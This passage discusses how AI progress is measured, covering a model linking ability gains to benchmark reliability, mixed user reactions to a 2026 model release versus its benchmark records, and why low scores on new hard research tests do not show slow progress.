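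Marcus complained about reliability in 2022, and the model helps explain why improvement looks slow. Raising a score from 50% to 95% on equally hard questions takes 2.9 units of ability, and raising it from 95% to 99.9% takes another 4.0. At six units a year, the first step takes about six months and adds 45 points, while the second takes eight months and adds fewer than five. The second step may still matter more to a company that wants to stop checking every answer, because it cuts errors from one in 20 to one in 1,000. It could take much longer if some errors come from a persistent weakness, such as misreading pictures.

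Users' experience doesn't always follow the benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra set records in November, but the reactions that thezvi collected were mostly negative. Many users complained that it misjudged what they wanted. The company Every said that none of its staff who tried the model had switched back to it, and that it was a step back for writing. People working on hard mathematics and logic were much happier. These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't measure a trend. But a series of tests built from mathematics problems and games could easily miss a real decline in writing or judgement.

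Sceptics have a weaker case when they cite a low score on a new and harder test. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the chosen Erdős problems, and none of the 135 papers by AI systems met the scientists' conditions. These results show that models still failed at most work of that kind in 2026, but they don't show that progress is slow, because HLE and ARC-AGI-3 began with scores just as poor. In First Proof, which uses new research problems in each round, the best score rose from six out of ten in June to nine in October. The trial of follow-up research has had only one round. Giving the same 15 ideas to next year's models, with the same lists of conditions and the same judge, would show how fast models are improving at such research.
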